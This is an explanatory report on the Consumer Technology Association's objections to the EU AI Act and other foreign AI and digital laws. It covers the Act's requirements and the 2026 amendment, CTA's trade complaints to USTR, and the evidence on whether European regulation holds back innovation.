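# The Consumer Technology Association on the EU AI Act and international AI regulation

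## The association and the European laws it opposes

The Consumer Technology Association (CTA) is the trade association of the US consumer technology industry. It owns CES, the annual technology fair in Las Vegas, which foreign officials also attend. It lobbies governments, publishes market research, writes technical standards and grades countries on innovation policy in a periodic scorecard. CTA argues that the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, slows innovation and discriminates against American companies, and it holds much the same view of the EU's other digital laws.

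Gary Shapiro is CTA's executive chair and chief executive, and Kinsey Fabrizio is its president. Shapiro has a law degree from Georgetown University and once worked as an assistant to a member of Congress.

### Members, standards and AI policy

CTA claims more than 1,200 member companies on its membership page, *The Association for Technology*. Its figure for small firms comes from a biography of Shapiro for a House of Representatives hearing, which reported more than 2,200 members, 80 percent of them small businesses and startups (Consumer Technology Association, 2020). By CTA's own numbers, membership has fallen by nearly half since 2020, either because companies left or because CTA changed what it counts. The 80 percent figure may still be about right, but CTA reported it for a much larger membership.

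CTA describes its other members in the same biography as "among the world's best-known brands" but does not name them. The European laws put their heaviest duties on a small number of very large companies, which therefore have far more at stake than a startup with a single product. The number of these companies that belong to CTA, and the share of its budget they supply, would be better evidence of its interest in the laws than its total number of members.

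CTA is also a standards body accredited by the American National Standards Institute. According to CTA's *Standards* page, anyone except a journalist may join one of its committees; members take part free and non-members pay an annual fee. CTA has produced more than 130 standards, according to *Enabling Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Brainstorming Session*, slides it presented to the institute in 2024. Several concern AI, including one that defines terms, one that covers security controls for machine-learning systems, and one that offers guidelines for trustworthy AI. This work gives CTA a second stake in the argument over regulation, because industry groups often propose voluntary standards as an alternative to detailed law, and under the AI Act the standards that help a company show compliance come from European bodies.

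CTA wants national AI rules in the United States so that companies face one law instead of a different one in each state. It wants these rules to be technology-neutral, addressing a harm whatever tool causes it, and risk-based, with stricter duties for more dangerous uses. It also wants lawmakers to consider existing law before adding to it. For example, an employer who rejects applicants because of their race already breaks the law, whether or not software is involved.

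The association's stated position is fairly close to the European approach. The European Commission, the EU's executive, also calls the AI Act risk-based, and the Act gives companies one set of AI rules across the member states. The association and the EU disagree over which uses deserve special duties and how heavy those duties should be.

### What the AI Act requires

The Act broadly defines the AI systems it covers as machine-based systems that infer from their input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The European Commission classes the vast majority of AI now used in the EU, such as spam filters and AI features in video games, as minimal or no risk, a category for which the Act has no rules.

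At the other end are nine banned practices:

- harmful manipulation and deception
- harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities
- social scoring
- predicting that an individual will commit a crime
- scraping the internet or CCTV indiscriminately to build facial recognition databases
- emotion recognition in workplaces and schools
- sorting people by biometric data to deduce certain protected characteristics
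- real-time remote biometric identification by police in public spaces
- generating sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material

Several of these bans are narrower than the summaries suggest. For example, the last one, introduced by a 2026 amendment, prohibits providers from selling a system intended to make such images, or one that foreseeably and reproducibly makes them and lacks reasonable safeguards. It does not stop a developer from building a general image generator.

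High-risk systems fall between banned systems and low-risk ones such as spam filters, and they need checks before sale. A system can be high-risk because it is used in a sensitive area listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and the management of workers, education, credit scoring, critical infrastructure, law enforcement, border control or the courts. Software that sorts CVs is a standard example. A system can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product, such as a lift or a toy, that needs an outside assessment under the EU product laws listed in Annex I.

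The provider, meaning the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, must then assess and reduce risks, use high-quality data, make the system log its activity, and write detailed technical documentation. It must also give clear information to the deployer (the organisation that uses the system), make human oversight possible, and reach a high level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. After the sale, it must monitor the system and report serious incidents. If a system in one of the Annex III areas poses no significant risk of harm, the provider can, under certain conditions, avoid the high-risk duties by documenting that judgment and registering the system.

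Transparency duties are lighter and reach more products. Chatbot providers must tell users they are dealing with a machine. Providers of systems that generate images, audio, video or text must add machine-readable marks to the output, and whoever publishes a deepfake must label it. The European Commission's *Safer and more transparent AI* (2026) extends the labelling duty to text on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it or taken editorial control.

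Developers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and which other companies build products on, have separate duties. They must document their models for the authorities and those companies, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content they used for training. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce what the Act calls systemic risks. The Commission's examples in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) include chemical and biological incidents, cyber offence and loss of control over the AI. Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice, written by independent experts, to show that they comply.

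Under the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, fines depend on the breach and the size of the company. For a banned practice, the maximum is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For most other breaches, including those of the high-risk and transparency duties, it is €15 million or 3 percent. For giving the authorities false or misleading information, it is €7.5 million or 1 percent. The European Commission's *Article 101* separately sets a maximum of €15 million or 3 percent for developers of general-purpose models.

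For small and medium-sized firms, Chapter XII reverses the rule and caps fines at the lower of the two amounts. A company with €100 billion in turnover could owe up to €7 billion for a banned practice, while a startup with €2 million in turnover could owe at most €140,000, or €60,000 for a breach of the high-risk duties. When setting a fine, authorities must weigh the gravity of the breach, the company's cooperation and whether it acted on purpose. If four fifths of CTA's members really are small, the headline figures are a poor guide to what most of them risk in fines. However, the paperwork may burden a small firm more than a large one.

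All this applies to American companies much as it does to European ones. *Article 2*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers any provider that puts an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. It also covers providers and deployers outside the EU when people use the system's output inside it. The Act therefore applies to a company in Ohio that runs CV-sorting software on its own servers for an employer in Paris, even if the company has no office in Europe.

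The Act does not apply to systems exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, to systems built solely for scientific research, or to research and testing before a product reaches the market, although it does cover tests in real-world conditions. Individuals who use AI for personal purposes have no deployer duties. Free and open-source systems are also exempt unless they are high-risk, fall under a ban or carry transparency duties.

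### The 2026 amendment and the current timetable

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages, which the EU has since changed. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package to simplify EU digital law, with one regulation on AI and another on the wider digital rulebook. The European Parliament passed the AI regulation on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, as Agence Europe reported. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, approved it on 29 June. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the duties for high-risk uses would have begun.

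According to the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, as were the national authorities and assessment bodies. The result was "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected". The legislators therefore gave companies more time to meet the high-risk duties, but kept the duties themselves. Their admission is relevant to CTA's case, but it concerns the EU's failure to have the standards and bodies ready.

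The dates below follow the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and the amending regulation. The deadline for older general-purpose models comes from *The EU AI Act implementation timeline*, a guide by the law firm Kennedys.

| Date | What applies |
| --- | --- |
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans; a duty on companies to promote AI literacy among staff |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of new general-purpose AI models |
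| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; enforcement of these, of the bans and of the general-purpose model rules |
| 2 December 2026 | The ninth ban, on sexual images without consent and child abuse material; marking of AI output by generators already on sale before August 2026 |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models already on sale before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III (originally 2 August 2026) |
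| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in products under Annex I (originally 2 August 2027) |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk duties for older systems intended for public authorities |

As of December 2026, the Act's bans, transparency duties and general-purpose model rules apply, but its high-risk duties, the longest list in the Act, do not yet bind anyone. Any effect those duties have had so far comes from companies anticipating and preparing for them.

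The delay postpones the duties for Annex III uses by 16 months, but some systems could stay exempt for longer. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt until their design changes significantly. A CV-sorting tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules indefinitely if its maker makes no such change. The exemption has a fixed end date only for systems intended for public authorities.

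The amendment also changed the Act's substance, in some ways that should please makers of consumer devices. Legislators narrowed the definition of a safety component to AI features that the provider intends to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, which excludes features solely for convenience, automation or better performance. They also removed machinery from the Act's direct scope, leaving the Commission to write AI safety requirements under the machinery law instead. Where other product laws already give equal protection, the Commission must specify by August 2027 which of the Act's requirements it can limit. This is close to CTA's request that AI rules take account of existing law.

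The EU now also gives "small mid-caps", firms that have just outgrown the small-business category, some of the relief it had reserved for small firms, such as simpler documentation. These firms get the lower ceiling on fines as well, except for banned practices. For a mid-cap with €100 million in turnover, the maximum fine for breaching the high-risk duties drops from €15 million to €3 million. The staff-training rule is softer for all companies, which must now support AI literacy rather than ensure a sufficient level of it.

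The largest companies got a more mixed result. They also benefit from the delay, but the amendment strengthened the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The office alone now supervises AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, with some exceptions, such as law enforcement and financial institutions. A company with both a leading model and a popular chatbot therefore deals mainly with one regulator instead of many, but that regulator can inspect premises, order access to systems and impose penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover for each day the company fails to comply.

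### The Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act

CTA also opposes two EU laws from 2022 that apply whether or not a company uses AI. One of them, the Digital Markets Act (DMA), puts special duties on the largest platforms, which the European Commission designates as "gatekeepers". For example, a gatekeeper may not rank its own services more favourably than a rival's in search results.

The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers illegal content and the risks that platforms create. Services with more than 45 million users in the EU must also assess those risks, take steps to reduce them and submit to audits. When such a service has a built-in AI system, its DSA risk assessment is also the starting point for judging that system under the AI Act, and the AI Office supervises the system.

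## CTA's objections to AI laws in Europe and elsewhere

CTA set out its objections to foreign AI laws most fully in a letter of 30 October 2025 to the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), which negotiates US trade terms. USTR invites companies and associations to submit complaints for the National Trade Estimate, its annual report on foreign trade barriers. The letter, *Request for Comments on Significant Foreign Trade Barriers* (2025), is 41 pages long and covers about 30 countries as well as the EU. Most of it concerns digital services taxes, platform rules, customs procedures and data localisation (rules that force companies to store data inside a country), and roughly three pages concern AI laws.

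### Four complaints about the AI Act

CTA makes four complaints about the AI Act:

1. The definition of AI is so broad that it captures common software that people would not usually call AI.
2. The Act regulates by level of risk but leaves companies unsure how to assess that risk.
3. The duties for high-risk systems are technically unfeasible, for example because they require "error-free datasets", and the division of responsibility between developers and deployers is unclear.
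4. The list of banned systems varies widely between the Commission's proposal and the positions of the Parliament and the Council.

The fourth complaint was out of date by October 2025, because the EU had settled on one text long before. CTA lists the Act under "existing measures" and dates its adoption to August 2024, but ends the entry by calling it a "proposed regulation" that the EU might adopt "as early as November". On 9 December 2023, the Commission welcomed a political agreement on the text, according to EU Reporter. The EU published the Act on 12 July 2024, according to JD Supra's *AI Watch*. CTA therefore probably wrote most of the entry in autumn 2023 and added the newer dates later.

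Other parts of the letter have the same problem. CTA describes Vietnam's Data Law as a draft in one annex and as a law in force in another. It also expects a British competition decision "by 22 October 2025", although the letter is dated eight days later.

The AI Act entry is old, so it does not mention that the bans and the duties for new general-purpose models already applied. Those duties matter a great deal to the American companies that build the most advanced models, but CTA mentions general-purpose AI only as a subject of "discussions and proposals".

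### Which complaints survive

CTA's complaint about the definition of AI was stronger against the Commission's 2021 draft, which covered software built with any technique on a list that included statistical methods and search and optimisation. That could have taken in a lot of ordinary business software. Article 3 of the adopted Act instead covers systems that infer from their input how to produce an output, and the preamble excludes systems that only execute rules written entirely by people. A billing program that adds a late fee after 30 days is therefore not AI. The definition still includes expert systems that reason from encoded knowledge, so CTA has a point about some older software.

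However, the Act's broad definition of an AI system closely follows one that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that includes the United States, adopted in 2023. A narrower definition would have moved the EU away from the international alignment that CTA wants. The broad definition also puts little burden on most companies, since most AI systems carry no duties under the Act.

CTA's complaint about assessing risk is its strongest. Under Article 6, a system for one of the sensitive uses in Annex III can be exempt from the high-risk duties if, for example, it performs a narrow procedural task or only does preparatory work for a human's assessment, unless it profiles people. Software that converts CVs to a common format probably qualifies, while software that scores applicants does not. A tool that extracts each applicant's work history and flags the gaps is harder to classify. The provider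 decides whether its own system is exempt, and a national authority can later overrule that decision.

Article 6 also required the Commission to publish guidelines with practical examples, but the deadline was 2 February 2026, so companies planning their compliance when CTA wrote did not have them.

CTA's only example of an unfeasible duty is a rule that the EU proposed in 2021 but never adopted. The draft required training, validation and testing data to be "free of errors and complete", which no large dataset is. Article 10 of the adopted Act requires this only "to the best extent possible" and in view of the system's intended purpose. Companies can meet this requirement, though it is still vague and they will need technical standards to know how much data cleaning is enough.

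The Act places a real administrative burden on providers. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), a provider must write technical documentation, complete a conformity assessment, issue a declaration of conformity and register the system in an EU database. It must repeat the assessment after any substantial change. That could be hard for providers whose software changes every few weeks, although Article 43 exempts changes to systems that keep learning after sale if the provider planned and documented those changes at the first assessment. CTA favours a similar arrangement in the United States. In its comments of 27 October 2025 to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), it asked the Food and Drug Administration to keep refining "Predetermined Change Control Plans" for medical AI.

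CTA's complaint about developers and deployers is partly right. The Act lists their duties separately, in Articles 16 and 26, and it is usually clear who must do what. But under Article 25, a company can become a provider without having built the system, if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or uses a system that was not high-risk for a high-risk purpose. An employer that buys a general-purpose chatbot and uses it to rank job applicants could therefore take on a developer's duties.

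CTA anticipated this kind of problem in its comments to OSTP of 14 March 2025, which noted that retailers may fall somewhere between developer and deployer. Article 25 of the EU AI Act settles one such case by making a retailer the provider if it sells another firm's high-risk system under its own brand, but the retailer would have to know to look for that rule. *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* (Kaminski and Selbst, 2026) calls the Act long and complicated and notes that it relies on institutions unfamiliar to many in the United States.

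CTA's complaint about the bans is unfounded as written. Article 5 of the AI Act fixed the list of banned practices and had applied for almost nine months by the date of CTA's letter. CTA could have argued that terms such as "manipulative" are hard to apply to a recommendation feed or a sales chatbot, but it did not.

### Brazil, Canada and Ecuador

Brazil's Senate passed AI Bill 2338/2023 (which CTA misnumbers as 2238/2023) in December 2024, and the bill was pending in the Chamber of Deputies when CTA wrote. CTA objects that the bill labels many types of AI as high-risk, does not clearly separate the rules for companies that build AI from those for companies that use it, gives a central regulator wide powers, and requires developers to comply fully even for low-risk uses. CTA cites no article of the bill for these objections, which makes them hard to check.

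CTA also objects to the copyright rules in Brazil's bill, which it says would require AI developers to disclose the Brazilian copyrighted works they used for training and to pay for them, retroactively. A company could then owe money for works it has already used, and it could not undo that use without retraining the model. In the March comments, CTA said developers should be free to train on publicly available copyrighted material unless the rights holder opts out. EU copyright law has had a similar opt-out for text and data mining since 2019, so it is closer to CTA's position than Brazil's bill is.

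In Canada, CTA wants the government to amend the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, part of Bill C-27, to reflect industry standards. But the bill died when the prime minister had Parliament prorogued on 6 January 2025, almost ten months before CTA sent its letter.

CTA also wants Canada to align with "the U.S. framework", meaning the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Three days earlier, it had listed the same framework among the "outdated" policies it asked OSTP to modernise, partly because state legislators were starting to use it as a baseline for binding law. CTA likes the framework as long as it stays voluntary, but it was asking Canada to align with a document it wanted rewritten.

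CTA also objects that Canada's Copyright Act has no specific exception for text and data mining. It argues that the resulting uncertainty could restrict AI training, so in this case it wants more legislation.

The Ecuadorian measure is a draft regulation from the country's data protection authority. CTA argues that the authority is overstepping, because another Ecuadorian law makes a different body responsible for AI. It also objects to mandatory human supervision, complex traceability standards, broad audit rights, and what it describes as blanket bans on real-time biometric identification and on generating synthetic content. The EU AI Act mostly requires labels on synthetic content, and its limits on police use of biometrics have exceptions. If the draft really bans all synthetic content, it goes much further than the AI Act and would outlaw general image generators that are legal in France.

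CTA calls the Ecuadorian duties discriminatory but names no rule that treats foreign companies differently from local ones. It says the restrictions and compliance costs disproportionately burden American businesses, especially startups and smaller firms, but does not explain why they would burden Ecuadorian businesses less.

This part of the letter does not discuss South Korea. Elsewhere, CTA criticizes the country's platform bills and competition authority at length, but it does not mention the AI Framework Act. That act was the second major national AI law after the EU's and was less than three months from taking effect.

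### What CTA asks the US government to do

CTA asks USTR to list all these measures in the 2026 National Trade Estimate and to take "a strong stand" against them in its reciprocal trade negotiations, in other talks with trading partners and under existing trade agreements. It also wants USTR to push foreign governments towards rules that are narrow, non-discriminatory, open to public comment and based on the best available evidence, and that allow enough time to comply. CTA does not say which articles of the AI Act the EU should change, or whether the EU should delay the Act. The Commission proposed a delay three weeks after the letter.

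In comments to the White House in March 2025, CTA urged the administration to oppose foreign governments that place excessive restrictions on AI models, "such as requiring pre-deployment testing", and to start by warning Europe against overreach in implementing the AI Act. The following month, Bloomberg's *US pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook* (2025) reported on a US government letter asking the EU to pause the Act's entire rollout unless it addressed American concerns. There is no evidence that CTA prompted the letter, and President Trump had already called European tech regulation "a form of taxation" in January.

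In October, CTA asked OSTP to support the principle that the country where a company is based should carry out any mandatory testing before deployment. This would spare developers from taking similar tests in a dozen countries. It would also mean that American models faced no mandatory tests anywhere unless the United States required them, and at the time it had no general requirement. If applied to every country, the principle would oblige the United States to rely on the Chinese government's tests of Chinese models, a consequence CTA does not discuss.

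The principle also fits the AI Act poorly. For most high-risk uses in Annex III, providers assess their own systems, and developers of the most advanced general-purpose models must evaluate their own models. European officials can check this work and demand access, but the Act does not generally require a government laboratory to test a product before sale.

### What the 2026 trade report adopted

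USTR listed the AI Act as a trade barrier in its 2026 National Trade Estimate, according to *Trump's Updated "Special Book"* (St. Louis, 2026). Melinda St. Louis directs the trade programme of Public Citizen, a consumer group that opposes how USTR uses the report. The October letter cannot explain the listing, because USTR had already added the Act in its 2025 report. NetChoice, which supported the addition, recorded it in *Trump's USTR Puts America First* (2025).

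CTA had also sent comments for the 2025 report, and it later thanked USTR for addressing several of the issues in them. CTA may have had some influence on that report, as may many others. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, another technology group, sent USTR a list of 516 digital trade barriers in 61 countries for the 2026 report. In its summary of that report (2026), the association picked out digital taxes, platform regulation, data localisation, content quotas and payments to news publishers, but did not mention AI laws.

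The 2026 report also covers AI policies in five other jurisdictions. Of these, St. Louis names Japan, for subsidising its own AI industry, and Korea and Ecuador, for their domestic procurement rules. These are traditional trade complaints about governments that favour local suppliers. CTA's complaints about AI are mostly about the cost of regulation, which is harder to present as a trade barrier when local companies face the same rules. Ecuador's procurement rules are also separate from the draft regulation that CTA criticised.

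A listing in USTR's annual trade barrier report has no legal force of its own. USTR described the report in the Federal Register (2025) as an inventory that helps it negotiate the removal of barriers and enforce trade agreements. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Impact of Reciprocal Trade Agreements Examined in Annual Trade Barrier Report* (2026), by spring 2026 the United States had signed a reciprocal trade agreement with Ecuador and announced a framework for one with the EU. It therefore had talks where it could raise such complaints. In September 2026 USTR invited comments for the 2027 report, so CTA could correct its entry on the AI Act.

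### Trade pressure without tariffs

CTA wants the US government to press other countries in trade talks, but it dislikes tariffs, the tool the Trump administration has mainly used to do so. TWICE's *CES 2026* reported that Shapiro, speaking at CES in January 2026, listed "trade restrictions and shifting tariffs" first among his examples of policies that were not working. He also criticised policies "shaped by fear instead of facts" and mandates on design instead of performance. Those remarks could apply to the AI Act, but TWICE did not report that he named it.

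The association had tried to reconcile the two positions in its March 2025 comments. It argued that the government should use its leverage from tariff negotiations to break down barriers, while avoiding tariffs that raise consumer prices. These goals are compatible if threatening a tariff is enough to remove the barriers, or if the United States has something else to offer. But a threat works only if the other side believes it, and if the government imposes the tariff, importers of consumer electronics, many of them CTA members, have to pay it.

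The National Trade Estimate is part of this problem. St. Louis recalled that Trump held up a copy of that year's report when he announced the "reciprocal" tariffs in April 2025. Six months later, CTA supplied material for the next edition. Public Citizen accuses technology associations as a group of trying to "weaponize tariffs and trade policy" against digital rules abroad. That overstates CTA's request, since its letter does not ask for tariffs, but CTA knew by then how the government might use the report.

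On 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs that Trump had imposed under emergency powers. According to the accounting firm BDO (2026), the government then imposed a 10 percent global tariff under a different law and opened trade investigations into dozens of economies, including the EU. The ruling removed one source of pressure on Europe, but CTA still faced the same dilemma.

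### CES, coalitions and international standards

CES gives CTA direct access to foreign governments. In a 2026 statement to a House subcommittee, CTA said "hundreds of government officials" were among the more than 148,000 people at that year's fair. Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP, also appeared at the fair in a conversation with Fabrizio.

On 6 January 2026, three foreign officials argued for shared AI rules at the fair. Broadband Breakfast's *CES26* (2026) pictured them with Tiffany Moore, a CTA senior vice president, but reported no remarks by her. Caitlín Higgins Ní Chinnéide, Ireland's consul general in the southwestern United States, defended the EU's approach, saying that AI technologies "require shared rules to scale". Vic Fedeli, Ontario's economic development minister, said that no single jurisdiction could govern AI alone. Hyung Du Choi, a member of South Korea's National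 Assembly who helped design its AI law, wanted to build trust through shared standards rather than outright restrictions, a position close to CTA's own.

CTA also thinks conflicting rules are expensive. In its October comments to OSTP, it asked the administration to promote international alignment of AI regulation and to encourage governments to recognise each other's frameworks, though it did not name the EU. CTA and Higgins Ní Chinnéide disagree over what everyone should align with. Higgins Ní Chinnéide was defending a binding law, whereas CTA, in its March comments, called for consensus in standards organisations and international bodies on security protocols for the most advanced models "aligned with the U.S. approach".

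CTA favours ISO 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI, as common ground between countries. A company certified under it can show the same certificate to customers in many countries. The certificate has limited legal value in Europe. Under Article 40 of the AI Act, regulators presume that a high-risk system complies if it meets European standards that the Commission has accepted, and ISO 42001 alone does not create that presumption. The certificate covers an organisation's processes, whereas the Act's checks mostly concern a particular product.

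The Act offers more support for mutual recognition. Article 39 allows assessment bodies in a non-EU country to do the checks that the Act assigns to outside assessors, if the EU has an agreement with that country. An American laboratory could then certify an American product for the European market. CTA has not specifically asked for this, though asking for it would be more practical than asking the EU to drop its own requirements.

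CTA was also one of more than 30 business groups that signed the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Coalition Letter Digital Trade USTR Greer* (2025). The groups urged USTR to write trade rules that encourage international standards, including for AI, and to take a stronger role in e-commerce talks at the World Trade Organization. They also wanted to ban countries from requiring companies to disclose source code or algorithms as a condition of doing business there.

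The AI Act lets authorities see the source code of a high-risk system only if they need it to judge compliance and other tests have proved insufficient. The US-Mexico-Canada Agreement, whose digital trade rules the coalition praised as a model, also allows regulators to obtain source code for a specific investigation.

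## Whether Europe's rules hold back innovation or target American firms

Gary Shapiro made CTA's broadest case against Europe in April 2024, in *Rather than Innovating on its Own, Europe is Kneecapping American Tech*, published by RealClearWorld. He wrote that 36 of the world's 50 largest technology companies were American, 10 were East Asian and three were European. He added that Europe had not produced a $100 billion technology company in 30 years, and that all its technology companies together were worth 30 percent as much as one of the four largest American ones.

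Shapiro called Europe a hub for ideas, and CTA's scorecard had just graded the EU highly. But he said European legislators hold back innovation because they "regulate first and ask questions later", a phrase he took from the consultant Klon Kitchen. He gave the AI Act as an example because of the compliance work it creates for startups.

He also accused Europe of stripping value from American competitors instead of building its own. The Commission had named six gatekeepers under the DMA, none European, and could fine each up to 10 percent of its global revenue. Shapiro warned that the cases against Alphabet, Apple and Meta could cost tens of billions of dollars that might otherwise pay for research and jobs. Brazil, India, Korea and Japan were considering similar laws. He wanted American leaders to call the European measures "discriminatory and predatory barriers to trade".

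### What has happened since 2024

The first DMA fines were far smaller than Shapiro feared. In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million, according to the Associated Press's *The European Union hits Apple and Meta with 700 million euros* (2025). Europe also now has a younger $100 billion company, Spotify, which was founded in Stockholm in 2006 and passed that value by early 2025. But Tews (2025), in *The US Cost of Europe’s Digital Markets Act*, counted 80 percent of the world's 25 largest companies as American and found one European firm, the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML, in 25th place.

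Shapiro cited iRobot, the American maker of the Roomba robot vacuum, as an example of the harm to smaller firms. Amazon agreed to buy iRobot for $1.7 billion in 2022 but abandoned the deal in January 2024 after European regulators raised competition concerns, and iRobot laid off nearly a third of its staff. Shapiro argued that the deal would have helped iRobot compete with state-supported Chinese rivals. iRobot went bankrupt in December 2025, and Picea, a Chinese company, took it over the next month, according to the University of Miami Law Review's *Blocked, Bankrupt, and Bought Abroad*.

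That is close to the outcome Shapiro feared. However, Fortune (2025) also blamed cheaper Chinese vacuums and supply chain problems, which had reduced iRobot's earnings since 2021, before Amazon made its offer. The European objections came under ordinary merger law, not the DMA or the AI Act, and the US Federal Trade Commission was also investigating the deal.

American business groups differ on how far the DMA has spread. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on Foreign Antitrust and Digital Trade* names Australia, Brazil, Japan, South Korea, Türkiye and the United Kingdom among countries that have adopted or are considering similar measures. But the technology group CCIA (2025) found that the DMA was losing its appeal as a global model. Both could be right, because a government that considers a law may never pass it. Japan and the United Kingdom have passed such laws, while Australia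 had not yet published a draft when CTA wrote to USTR in October 2025.

Shapiro sounds friendlier when he speaks in Europe. In Amsterdam in October 2024, six months after the article, he told Euronews that the battle was "not between Europe and the US" but against totalitarianism (Davies, 2024, *Why balancing Europe’s AI regulations is a difficult juggling act for start-ups*). He welcomed the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, but said there was concern that other rules, especially on AI, made it harder for small companies to start. In January 2026 he told Marr that large companies can absorb compliance costs while small innovators struggle (Marr, 2026, *The Big Ideas Shaping CES 2026 And What They Mean*). Marr's account does not name Europe on this point.

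In Milan in October 2026, Shapiro praised Europe's freedom of speech, engineering education and medical technology. He told Vels (2026), in *‘Europe’s culture of freedom acts as a magnet for talent’*, that complex regulation and slow access to capital sometimes held startups back, and suggested that Europe change its pension systems to release money for innovation. The 2024 article had not mentioned a shortage of private capital. By adding it, Shapiro moved closer to his critics, who think the shortage matters more than regulation.

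The Consumer Technology Association (CTA) has kept the harder line in Washington. In its *CTA Statement for the Record* (2026), written for congressional hearings on trade in April, it complains of foreign governments "advancing regulations that target U.S. companies".

### The case for shared rules

Defenders of the European laws argue that people adopt technology more readily if they trust it, and that one European law is easier to follow than 27 national ones. Meyers (2025), in *Better Regulation and the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*, makes the second argument with some reservations. At best, EU regulation replaces inconsistent national laws, so a startup can sell in Lisbon and Warsaw without changing its product or compliance work.

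Some founders see benefits in the rules. Alexandra Pinto Castellanos, who studied at Stanford and founded the AI chip company Hoursec in the Netherlands, told Davies that privacy rules were needed to stop AI getting out of control. Parya Lotfi, a co-founder of the deepfake-detection company DuckDuckGoose, said European privacy law restricted the data her company could use, but also led it to build systems that need less data. She added that high performance in AI generally still depends on access to a lot of data.

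Daniel Solove, a law professor at George Washington University, argues on TeachPrivacy that deregulation would reduce the useful kind of innovation, in which companies find ways to make products safe and private. An opinion article in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) argues that refusing to weaken the AI Act would help European AI companies by making competition with foreign ones fairer. CTA could cite that as evidence of protectionism, but the article argues for holding European and foreign companies to the same rules.

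### Whether regulation caused Europe's lag

Shapiro's count of companies cannot show that the AI Act or the DMA held Europe back. When he published it, the AI Act was four months from entering into force, and the first gatekeepers had been subject to the DMA's duties for about a month. Europe's lag is also much older than either law, and older than the GDPR, which began to apply in 2018. As Meyers notes, Europe missed the 1990s boom in productivity that information technology brought to American services.

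Older regulation could still be part of the explanation. Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, wrote a report for the Commission on European competitiveness in 2024. According to Meyers's summary, Europe trails the United States in productivity largely because Americans can adopt new technology quickly across the economy. Draghi wanted the EU to simplify its digital laws, but also called for an extra €750 billion to €800 billion of investment a year to meet its competitiveness and climate targets.

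Opponents of regulation tend to quote the first half of that advice. *Europe's TechReg Paradox* (Sánchez de la Cruz, 2025) cites Draghi's finding that Europe missed the digital revolution and blames Europe's position largely on overregulation, noting that the EU has introduced nearly 100 technology laws in a decade. That count is weak evidence by itself, since one demanding law can cost companies more than twenty minor ones.

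The German Marshall Fund (GMF), a transatlantic think tank, took three US state lawmakers to Paris and Brussels in December 2025 to meet politicians, officials, researchers and companies. GMF concluded in *Beyond "US Innovates, Europe Regulates"* that Europe's more immediate barriers to innovation are fragmented capital markets, energy costs, the difficulty of keeping talent, and access to computing power and data. It also thought the AI Act could explain little of Europe's lag because many of the Act's provisions did not yet apply. These conclusions come from a study tour, and GMF did not measure how much each barrier matters.

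People with quite different interests have emphasised investment. In *The EU's AI Power Play*, Csernatoni (2025) warns that deregulation could weaken democratic oversight and wants Europe to invest more and build its own digital infrastructure. Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the industry association DIGITALEUROPE, also put investment at the centre of Europe's prospects, along with public procurement, adoption and scale, according to Tech.eu's *DIGITALEUROPE* (2026).

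Anu Bradford, the law professor who coined the term "Brussels effect" for the global reach of EU rules, rejects the idea that Europe must choose between digital regulation and innovation. Bradford attributes the lack of large European technology companies partly to difficulty raising money and punitive bankruptcy laws. If founders can spend years paying off a failed company's debts, fewer people will start risky companies, and fewer investors will find one worth funding.

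Bradford's argument is a good defence of the GDPR and the AI Act, but a weaker one of European regulation in general, because bankruptcy law and many of the national rules that keep capital markets separate are also regulation. Shapiro's article blamed "a system of rules and regulations", which could include both. But if Bradford is right, CTA is asking Washington to press Europe about the wrong laws.

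The evidence of harm is better for the GDPR, the one European law that Shapiro said he welcomed. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and colleagues, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps on Google Play from 2016 to 2019. It found that the law drove about a third of available apps out of the store, and that the number of new apps entering fell by half in the quarters after the law took effect. Using a model of how users choose apps and how developers decide to launch them, the paper estimated that the GDPR would reduce both app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third in the long run.

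Those are large effects, and the drop in new apps matters more for innovation than the departure of old ones, some of which hardly anyone used. The main comparison is between the periods before and after the law, so other changes to the app market in 2018 could account for part of the drop. The estimate of consumer benefit also leaves out any gains from better privacy. The result may not apply to the AI Act, because the GDPR covers almost any app that handles personal data, while the Act imposes no duties for most AI systems.

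The GDPR has also done less for the single market than its supporters hoped. Authorities interpreted it differently across member states and sometimes within them. Meyers fears the same for the AI Act, since a data-protection authority and a product-safety authority may interpret the same principle differently. Meyers also says technology companies have occasionally slowed or paused AI features in Europe at least partly because of the Act. The Commission can add uses to the high-risk list, so an investor may fund a product that later becomes subject to expensive obligations. Even so, Meyers agrees with Bradford that other factors seem to matter much more for European growth.

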